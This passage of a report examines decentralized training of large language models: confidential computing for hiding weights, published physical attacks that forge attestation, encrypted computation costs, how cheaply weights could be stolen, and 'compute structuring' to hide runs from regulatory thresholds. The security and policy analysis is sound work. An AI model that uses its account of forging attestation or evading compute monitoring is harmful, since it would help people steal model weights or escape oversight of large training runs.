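Later users could check Covenant-72B's jointly trained checkpoints with the same method if the updates were still available. They could not check the chat version this way, because Covenant AI made it offline. Liu and Sharma's signed training record could help, because it lets outsiders ask whether a particular text was used in training. For example, a user could check whether the company had trained the model on a benchmark's questions, provided the company had not tampered with the recording program.

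## Keeping weights secret on hardware someone else controls

The owner of a computer can normally read everything in its memory, including a model that it is training. Organizers who want to keep the weights from participants would need machines whose memory the owners cannot read. Confidential computing aims to provide this with special hardware and slows training only slightly, but researchers have repeatedly broken it with cheap devices. Cryptography can hide the weights without special hardware, but so far it works only for small models and makes training much slower.

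### From a key in the chip to a protected program

In confidential computing, the processor runs a program in a protected virtual machine and encrypts its memory with keys that the hardware owner's operating system never receives. Intel's current version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Intel also has an older system, SGX, which protects single programs.

Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, describe how Manifold Labs' cloud platform, Targon, uses TDX on machines that belong to anonymous providers. It works as follows:

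1. Each processor has a secret key that Intel has certified. The processor can use it to vouch for signed statements, which outsiders can trace back to Intel.
2. Targon prepares a virtual machine for a provider and encrypts its disk with a new random key. It gives this key to a key server, along with a hash of the software that the virtual machine should load at startup.
3. The provider downloads the virtual machine and starts it. The processor computes a hash of the software that actually loads.
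4. The virtual machine sends a signed report containing this hash to the key server, and an Intel service checks the signature. This is called attestation.
5. If the two hashes match, the key server releases the disk key in a form that only this virtual machine can use. If the provider has changed the software, the hashes differ and the disk stays encrypted.
6. About every 72 minutes, the virtual machine has to send a new report. It must include a fresh random number from a validator, so the provider cannot reuse an old report. It also includes a signed statement from NVIDIA's hardware that the GPUs are genuine and in confidential mode.

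The organizers of a training run could release the key to a checkpoint in the same way. They would also have to encrypt participants' updates so that only attested machines could use them to rebuild newer checkpoints.

Targon seems to be the closest existing system to a training network of this kind. Customers can rent GPUs or run models on it, but Patidar and colleagues do not report a training run or the number of machines. None of the large decentralized runs appears to have used confidential hardware to hide its weights from participants.

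### What NVIDIA's hardware protects, and what it costs

NVIDIA's H100, H200 and B200 chips extend the protection to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that this protects the weights in the processor and in the GPU's memory. The hardware and its driver also encrypt data and commands sent from the processor to the GPU, and traffic between GPUs in the same server.

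Some gaps remain:

- The hardware does not encrypt traffic to other servers, so the training software has to do this.
- The owner can switch the machine off, and can see when it sends data and how much.
- Attestation shows which program started, but a flaw in that program could still leak the weights.
- Targon requires recent Intel server processors and NVIDIA data center GPUs. A training run with the same rules would exclude the consumer graphics cards that took part in INTELLECT-2.

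Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, trained models on a server with eight B200s, with the protection on and off:

| Model | Time per step, unprotected | Time per step, protected | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, only some of them used for each token | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

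The extra time comes from encrypting the traffic between GPUs, while the calculations are as fast as before. Generating text requires less of this traffic, so the overhead is only 1% to 3% if the software is well configured. It can be far higher if a model does not fit in GPU memory, because the software then has to keep moving weights over the encrypted link between the CPU and the GPU. *PipeLLM* (2024) measured throughput drops of up to 88% in this situation.

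Each participant in Covenant-72B also had eight B200s. If the overhead were 13% there too, the 20 minutes of inner steps would take about 23 minutes. In confidential mode, network cards cannot write directly to GPU memory, so updates must pass through the processor at about 10 gigabytes per second. This is a serious limit for data centers with fast links between servers, but in Covenant-72B it would add only about 0.2 seconds to each 2 GB upload.

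Asad and Grunseid measured only one server and did not test whether the protection withstands attacks.

### When the owner can open the server

Intel and AMD designed these protections for data centers, where a cloud company controls who can touch the machines. In an open training run, the person with physical access may be the attacker.

The main weak point is the memory, which sits on separate modules outside the processor. An owner can place a small device between a module and the motherboard. The device reads only encrypted data, but current server processors encrypt the same value at the same address in the same way every time. An attacker can therefore recognize repeated values and sometimes work out secrets from them. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, calls this a step back from Intel's earlier design for personal computers. Intel made the change to protect up to 1 terabyte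 of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

Researchers published three attacks of this kind in 2025 and a fourth in 2026:

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Systems affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | SGX and SEV-SNP | Extracted sensitive data from protected memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | SGX | Extracted an attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP | Extracted Intel attestation keys and, on AMD, a program's signing keys |
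| DDRop (2026) | Described as low | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP | Made processors accept outdated data and, on TDX, forged attestation |

KU Leuven, whose researchers built Battering RAM, reports that the attack needed only limited access to the motherboard and that the manufacturers' fixes for an earlier attack did not stop it. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap with second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Both attacks worked only with DDR4, an older type of memory.

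TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5, which current servers use. Chuang and colleagues took the key from an Intel machine with all security updates installed. With such a key, an attacker can sign a false report for any computer. One forged report contained nonsensical hashes and still passed at Intel's highest trust level, according to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The attacker must also control the operating system (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*), but a participant already does.

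The attack also undermined GPU attestation, and it did not require breaking into a GPU. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, so their GPU programs passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits another weakness, the processor's inability to tell whether the data it reads from memory is the latest version. The paper's device makes the processor continue with old data. It runs at the memory's full speed and takes minutes to install.

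Patidar and colleagues published their description of Targon nine months after TEE.fail. They assume that providers have full physical control of their machines but cannot forge attestation signatures. TEE.fail had already shown that someone with physical control can forge these signatures on the types of processor Targon uses.

### How the manufacturers responded

Intel and AMD do not plan to fix these problems in existing products. In its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated that its products do not protect against physical attacks of this kind. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for planning no countermeasures. Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, no update can change the memory encryption in current processors.

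Chuang and colleagues suggest two remedies that do not require new chips. A network can check that a machine is in a secure data center, or send secrets only to specific processors known to be in safe places. Some blockchain networks are introducing both. An open training run could let strangers rent approved servers, but its security would then depend on the data centers' staff, and it would have to exclude anyone whose server is at home or in an office.

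Some attacks need no physical access, so keeping the machines in a data center would not prevent them. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software attack on SEV-SNP that lets whoever controls the host machine read and change protected memory or forge attestation. *SKYFALL* extracts data from protected virtual machines through a flaw in how AMD processors look up recently used data. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with updates, and organizers can refuse machines without them, but SKYFALL got around fixes for an earlier attack.

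The connection to an attested machine can also be vulnerable. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could let a client verify a genuine protected machine and then secretly redirect the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. In a training run, the organizers could therefore send the weights to a compromised machine after verifying a genuine one.

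### One broken machine is enough

Every machine in a data-parallel run holds the whole model, so in a run with 70 machines, an attacker who breaks the protection on one can take all the weights, even if the other 69 are perfectly protected. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the same problem on Secret, a blockchain network whose machines all share one master key. They obtained that key by breaking the protection on a single machine.

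Confidential hardware can still reduce accidental leaks and casual theft. In the earlier example with 70 participants, cutting each one's chance of leaking the weights from 2% to 0.2% would reduce the chance of at least one leak from 76% to 13%.

This calculation does not apply to someone who joins to steal the model. The equipment for TEE.fail costs less than renting a Covenant-72B server for a day. The attacker would not have to open that server, because a key from a cheaper Intel machine could sign a false report. The regular checks might not reveal the theft, since the attacker could keep signing valid-looking reports. If the organizers also split the model among participants, one compromised machine would expose only the stage it holds.

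### Attestation as proof of honest work

Attestation can also show that a participant ran the prescribed training program. The program could create a signing key inside the protected virtual machine and include the public key in the attestation report, so an update with a valid signature would have to come from that program. If the program also chose the training data and checked the data's hash, the participant could not skip steps, use other data or copy someone else's update.

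This would add about 10% to 13% to training time, slightly less than Su and colleagues' random checks, and would cover every step. Like those checks, it would stop participants from improving their software and could not detect poisoned text in the prescribed data.

Organizers do not need confidential GPUs if they only want to ensure that training is done correctly. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a protected program on the CPU sends the heavy calculations to an ordinary GPU and repeats a random sample of them to check the results. The program also performs the model updates, so a cheating owner can falsify only the gradients. This method works with older GPUs, but the owner can read any weights that the GPU uses.

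An attacker who forges an attestation can copy the weights and also submit false updates that appear to come from the official program. Organizers would therefore still need to test updates or audit some of the work.

### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with numbers it cannot read. A toy version uses a secret key, such as 101, and hides each value by adding a random multiple of the key. The value 3 becomes $3 + 7 \times 101 = 710$, and 4 becomes $4 + 5 \times 101 = 509$. A computer without the key can add these to get 1,219 or multiply them to get 361,390. The key holder divides the results by 101 and keeps the remainders, 7 and 12, which are the correct sum and product.

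This toy version is easy to break. Real schemes also add small random errors, which grow with every multiplication. Before the errors become too large, the computer has to refresh the encrypted numbers in a slow process called bootstrapping.

In *Felid*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small two-layer language model this way. A batch of 16 texts took 650.6 seconds on an H200, eight times faster than the previous best method. Bootstrapping took about 60% of that time. Without encryption, the batch would require roughly 170 billion operations, which an H200 should finish in less than a hundredth of a second, so the encrypted version was probably at least 65,000 times slower.

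The method encrypts the customer's data and a small adapter, but the server can still read the rest of the model's weights. Encrypting those too would slow the computation, because multiplying two encrypted numbers takes longer than multiplying an encrypted number by a readable one.

The same limitation applies to a larger experiment in *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues, 2025), which used Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Outside machines processed encrypted data and gradients but used the model's public weights. *HE-OFT* (2026) rejects encrypted training as impractical at its scale. Participants instead train adapters on unencrypted data and encrypt only what they contribute.

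### Computing on secret shares

In secure multiparty computation, several parties each hold a random-looking share of every secret number. For example, two parties could hold 50 and −43 as shares of a weight of 7. To multiply the weight by a public number such as 3, each party multiplies its own share by 3, and the results, 150 and −129, add up to 21. To multiply two secret numbers, the parties have to exchange messages, and comparing numbers takes several rounds of exchanges.

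In *VeilTune*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used this method to fine-tune RoBERTa-large, a language model with about 355 million parameters. The two parties trained an adapter for 150 steps on short movie-review sentences. Training took 2.5 hours on a fast local network, and each party's communication totaled 3.9 terabytes. At 200 megabits per second, which is closer to the speed of an internet connection, training took 27.7 hours.

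The original model was public in this experiment, which greatly reduced communication. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) aims to hide the model as well as the data. By its figures, which Xie and colleagues cite, training all of RoBERTa-large's weights on secret shares took 65.9 hours and 67.4 terabytes of communication on a local network. Covenant-72B has about 200 times as many parameters as RoBERTa-large.

Earlier systems saved time by revealing some intermediate results to the data owner. Xie and colleagues showed that the data owner could use these results from just 32 examples to build a copy of the adapter that agreed with the original on 99.2% of test inputs. A system meant to keep weights secret therefore has to hide nearly every calculation that uses them.

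Direct measurements of the slowdown are rare. *Evaluating Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning in Critical Infrastructures* (2021) found that training a small network on secret shares took about 350 times as long as normal on CPUs, and the slowdown was larger on GPUs.

Secret sharing also fails if the parties combine their shares. Xie and colleagues assume that both parties follow the rules and that a third, independent party supplies random numbers. In an open run, one person could pose as all three.

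### The same training round under each method

This section estimates how much time each method would add to the 20 minutes of inner steps in a Covenant-72B round. The figures for encrypted computation are only rough estimates because they assume that the slowdowns in small experiments also apply to a model with 72 billion parameters.

| Method | Time for the inner steps | Whom the organizers must trust to keep the weights secret |
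|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20 minutes | Every participant |
| Confidential hardware | About 23 minutes | Intel or AMD, NVIDIA, the operators of the key server, and everyone with physical access to a server |
| Secret shares | About 5 days | The parties holding the shares not to combine them, and the supplier of the random numbers |
| Homomorphic encryption | About 2.5 years | Whoever holds the decryption key, which could be the organizers themselves |

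The estimates for secret shares and homomorphic encryption are both probably too low. The estimate for secret shares uses the slowdown measured on ordinary processors and leaves out the time to send data over the internet. The estimate for homomorphic encryption comes from an experiment in which the server could read most of the weights. Even if training on secret shares were 100 times faster, the inner steps would still take more than an hour.

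## Whether frontier or sensitive models could be trained this way

To train a secret frontier model, an open network would have to gather enough compute, hide the weights from the people who supply the compute, and give the model's owner a reason not to use a data center. A network with enough compute could still leak the weights.

### How far behind the open runs are

Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. For an ordinary language model, a common estimate is six operations per parameter and token. For Covenant-72B, this gives

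$$6 \times 72.7 \text{ billion} \times 1.1 \text{ trillion} \approx 4.8 \times 10^{23}.$$

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized training runs had used between $6 \times 10^{22}$ and $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five and a half years.

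The 2026 runs did not keep up this pace. Grok 4, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, was still the largest known run on Epoch AI's list in July 2026.

| Run | Approximate compute (FLOP) | How many times more Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | $6 \times 10^{22}$ | 8,000 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ | 1,000 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | $2.6 \times 10^{22}$ | 19,000 |
| Orion-100B (2026) | $6.6 \times 10^{20}$ | 760,000 |

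With 20-fold growth, the largest run would have passed $10^{25}$ FLOP by the end of 2026. No joint run with published figures appears to have come close to that amount.

However, the frontier may be nearer than Grok 4 suggests. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic stated that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used at most $10^{26}$ FLOP. That is only about 200 times as much as Covenant-72B used. Another user replied that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. An open project with the same compute would also need data and training methods as good as Anthropic's.

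### Finding 200 times as much compute

In Covenant-72B, about 17 servers each processed 11.8 million tokens per 21-minute round. The whole network therefore performed roughly $7 \times 10^{16}$ operations per second, and at that rate it would take about 45 years to reach $10^{26}$ operations. Finishing in 100 days would take about 2,800 such servers, if adding servers did not make training less efficient.

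With DiLoCo, it probably would. Epoch AI's estimate that 10,000 participants would need six times the compute follows if every eightfold increase in their number costs a factor of 1.5, as the first one does:

$$1.5^{\log_8 10{,}000} \approx 1.5^{4.4} \approx 6$$

Organizers could make up for this loss with more servers, but those would cause further losses. By the same rule, they would need about 19,000 servers instead of 2,800. At Cruz's price of $50 an hour per server, 100 days would cost about $2.3 billion instead of $340 million. Nobody has tested the rule near this scale, and newer methods may lose less.

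Epoch AI concludes from two earlier networks that decentralized networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins on their own computers, peaked at $2.43 \times 10^{18}$ operations per second. At that speed, a network could complete a training run of about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, similar in scale to GPT-4's, in 100 days and one of $10^{26}$ FLOP in about 16 months. The second network, Bitcoin, has miners who own about $30 billion of equipment. That sum would pay for a one-gigawatt AI data center, which could train a model with $3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP.

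Both comparisons are loose. Kryś and colleagues point out that simulating proteins is a different kind of work from training a language model. Bitcoin's specialized machines cannot train models, so they show only how much people will spend when the rewards are high enough.

The world has plenty of suitable chips. Epoch AI counts the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, of which the largest data centers hold about 300,000. It says the five best-funded AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But the rest belongs to owners who mostly have other uses for it, and a network would have to pay them more than their other customers do.

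### The trillion-parameter run that did not appear

The most ambitious plan of 2026 was the trillion-parameter model that Teutonic promised after taking over Covenant AI's old subnet on Bittensor. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) gave mid-to-late May as the date for the training run.

This does not appear to have produced a trillion-parameter model by December. The subnet instead held a contest from June to August that produced Teutonic-I, which has 8.6 billion parameters, although the subnet markets it as having 10 billion. Participants downloaded the best model so far, trained it on their own and submitted the result. Validators then compared the two models on the same text and replaced the old one if the new one was clearly better, which happened in 203 of 2,163 attempts.

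Teutonic-I scored 75.3% on MMLU, compared with 67.1% for Covenant-72B, according to Dendrite Holdings. That is a good result for a small model, but the participants took turns instead of pooling their machines, so the contest does not show that the network can train a model too large for any one participant.

TAO Daily also reported on bigger models. *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer* announced one with 24 billion parameters, and *Connito just released their whitepaper. Here’s what’s interesting about the subnet* credited the subnet in May with training at more than 80 billion. Neither seems to have led to a finished model. The next model has 110 billion parameters, but they were still random numbers in the version greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes.

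Covenant-72B's method would not work for a trillion-parameter model without larger servers. The weights alone would take 2 terabytes at 16 bits each, while eight B200 chips have about 1.5 terabytes of memory. Each compressed update would be about 27 GB and take 33 minutes to upload at 110 megabits per second. Splitting the model into stages would solve the memory problem, but the participants would still have to supply the compute.

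### Measured against RAND's security levels

Even if a network gathered enough machines, it might not be able to protect the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), published by the American research institute RAND, sets out a five-level scale for judging how well a developer protects a model. Each level is defined by the attackers that the developer could probably stop.

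| Level | Attackers | Typical resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

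An open data-parallel run would not even reach SL1, because the organizers send the model to anyone who joins. A thief could have rented a suitable server for about $50 an hour and downloaded Covenant-72B in 39 minutes without any hacking.

In a permissioned run, vetting might keep amateurs out. But the vetted participants are insiders, and from SL3 upward developers have to guard against insiders. With 30 participants, each would have to protect its copy of the model to that standard, because a thief could steal it from whichever participant had the weakest security.

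Splitting the model makes theft harder, but how much harder depends on the design. If newcomers always go to the stage with the fewest machines, 16 A100s rented at $1.25 an hour each could be enough to collect a 16-stage model. Random placement and scrambling would raise the cost of theft, but a criminal group with $1 million could rent many machines under different names. Confidential hardware would stop most amateurs, but the equipment for the published attacks on it costs less than $1,000, so a skilled attacker at SL2 could afford it.

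Nevo and colleagues recommend that developers keep the weights on a few closely monitored systems and let as few people as possible use them. An open run needs more machines and more people to grow, so it becomes less secure as it approaches the frontier.

### Outsourcing only the rollouts

To save hardware, an owner could train a secret model on its own machines and outsource only the rollouts, as Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-2. But the strangers generating them would still need the weights. The owner could try to change this in several ways:

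- It could send out only old weights. But at 22 minutes per step, a delay of four steps would leave a thief with a model only about an hour and a half out of date.
- It could round the weights to 4 bits. The stolen copy would be slightly worse, but also smaller and easier to run.
- It could split the model among the participants. They could still collude to put it together, and every token would have to pass through all the stages. With 16 stages and 50 milliseconds between them, a 2,000-token answer would take about 27 minutes. The network could work on many answers at once, but each takes up memory while it waits.
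- It could generate the answers itself and have participants only score them, for example by running the programs that the model wrote. Participants would then see text but no weights. The owner would still have to do the most expensive part, and participants could use the answers to train an imitation.
- It could have participants generate answers with a public model. This keeps the secret model safe, but that model would then learn from another model's answers instead of from its own successes and mistakes.

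The last option is the most practical. Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-2 collected four million answers from outside machines, and a company could use a dataset like this to train a secret model in its own data center. The open network would then supply training data, which the company would have to check for poisoned answers.

### When the training data is the secret

Sensitive data poses a risk even if the weights are public. In Covenant-72B, participants downloaded the training text in prepared pieces. If a company trained on its customers' emails this way, strangers would receive the emails. In reinforcement learning, the company would also have to send participants its training problems, which may have been expensive to write.

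Kryś and colleagues see more promise in the opposite arrangement, in which the owners of private data train on their own machines and share only updates. Training could then use conversations, car data or security camera recordings that their owners would not give to an AI company. The researchers think this may give decentralized training an advantage over ordinary training.

Federated learning research has shown that model updates can reveal the data used to compute them. The model can also memorize passages from its training data, so its owners might expose private text if they publish the weights.

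Private data also makes the work harder to check. If a hospital trains on its patients' records, a validator without those records cannot repeat the training or run Gauntlet's assigned-data test. The validator can still limit the size of the hospital's update and test the result on public text, but neither step would reveal a well-hidden backdoor. The arrangement therefore suits a few institutions that know each other and have signed contracts better than it suits a network of strangers.

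### Who would choose an open network?

Epoch AI thinks frontier companies are unlikely to train over the open internet, because they can afford to build more efficient data centers. Pluralis-8B processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a centralized run on H100s, according to Avraham and colleagues. Orion-100B ran at about 65% of the speed of machines in one place, so its machines would have to be at least 35% cheaper to compensate. Kryś and colleagues add that large companies can quickly adopt any improvement that the open projects make.

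Cruz argues that open networks can be cheaper. A full copy of Orion-100B ran on 16 chips that together cost $20 an hour, while a Covenant-72B server cost $50 an hour but was much faster. Training Orion-100B cost about $2,900 in total, or $4.40 for every $10^{18}$ operations. Covenant-72B cost $3.40 for the same number of operations, or $4.90 if participants whose updates went unused are counted. Orion-100B was much cheaper to join but not clearly cheaper to train. Training could become cheaper if Macrocosmos manages to use interruptible machines, which cloud companies rent out at discounts of up to 90% because they can take them back at short notice.

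The advocates' better argument is that decentralized training could help people who have no data center. Avraham and colleagues want to combine the hardware of universities, independent researchers and individuals, none of whom could train a large model alone. When INTELLECT-2 began, Clark (2025) wrote in *Import AI 409* that its success would "further alter the number of potential players on the AGI gameboard". Kryś and colleagues suggest that cheap, collectively owned models could prevent a few companies from gaining too much power. Even if open networks never catch up, Epoch AI expects that they could produce larger open models than would otherwise exist.

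These are reasons to train a public model together, but they matter little to an organization that wants to keep its model to itself and can pay for a cluster. Pluralis is the main exception, because it wants to pool strangers' machines and sell access to the resulting model.

Prime Intellect's own choices support this view. It has more experience with open runs than almost anyone else, but after two runs over the internet, it wanted a better model and trained the larger INTELLECT-3 on a central cluster. It now sells cloud computing. This does not mean the decentralized method failed, and Epoch AI thinks INTELLECT-3's success prepares the way for larger decentralized reinforcement learning.

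### One company, several data centers

A company that cannot get enough electricity in one place can instead connect several of its own data centers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over sites near 23 gas power plants. The analyst Dylan Patel said in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that Microsoft has signed contracts worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers with fiber-optic cable.

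People also often use "decentralized training" to mean one company training a model across several of its own data centers. Kryś and colleagues propose calling that "distributed" and keeping "decentralised" for runs on machines that a community provides. Both kinds can use DiLoCo, but their security is very different. A company with several sites has more buildings to guard and has to encrypt the traffic between them, but it does not give the weights to strangers. Google and OpenAI have already trained frontier models across several data centers.

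### Rules that depend on finding large data centers

Governments can regulate frontier training more easily if it requires a few enormous data centers. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The law applies wherever the chips are, but officials first have to find out that a training run took place. Epoch AI warns that decentralized projects could limit which models such rules can be enforced on in practice.

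A developer could also hide a large run by dividing it among cloud companies, a tactic Kryś and colleagues call compute structuring. If 20 companies each supplied $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about as much as Covenant-72B used, the total would reach the EU's threshold without any of them noticing. They might see the parts exchanging data, but INTELLECT-1's servers did so only about every 38 minutes, and a developer could make the exchanges less frequent. Unlike an open run, this doesn't rely on strangers, so it would suit someone who wants to keep the model secret.

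The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that such fears are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough chips for a frontier run, even across many sites. Cloud companies know how much computing power their customers use and could report it to the government, and new fiber-optic cables are hard to hide. Transformer adds that reinforcement learning could weaken this argument because it needs less communication. But the AI researcher Ege Erdil cautioned that nobody yet understands this type of training well enough to be sure.

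backslashN worries that agreements based on monitoring large clusters will fail if developers can build dangerous models with less compute than expected. Open runs are still well below Anthropic's figure of $10^{26}$ FLOP, but better training methods could lower the compute required while the networks grow.

Kryś and colleagues propose several responses:

- Cloud companies should check who their customers are and monitor for signs of divided training runs. Mechanisms built into the chips could help.
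- Export controls should consider memory speed and the connections between chips in a server, as well as the chips' computing power. They expect export controls to remain useful because low-communication methods do not reduce the number of chips a run needs.
- Researchers should estimate how much compute people could pool from consumer graphics cards and small data centers.
- Governments should weigh how much risk decentralized training adds to what already exists, and society should prepare for capable models to spread.

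*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a later proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, goes much further. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A single Covenant-72B server would be slightly above that limit, but the home computers in Pluralis-8B would be far below it, and their owners would not appear in any cloud company's customer records.
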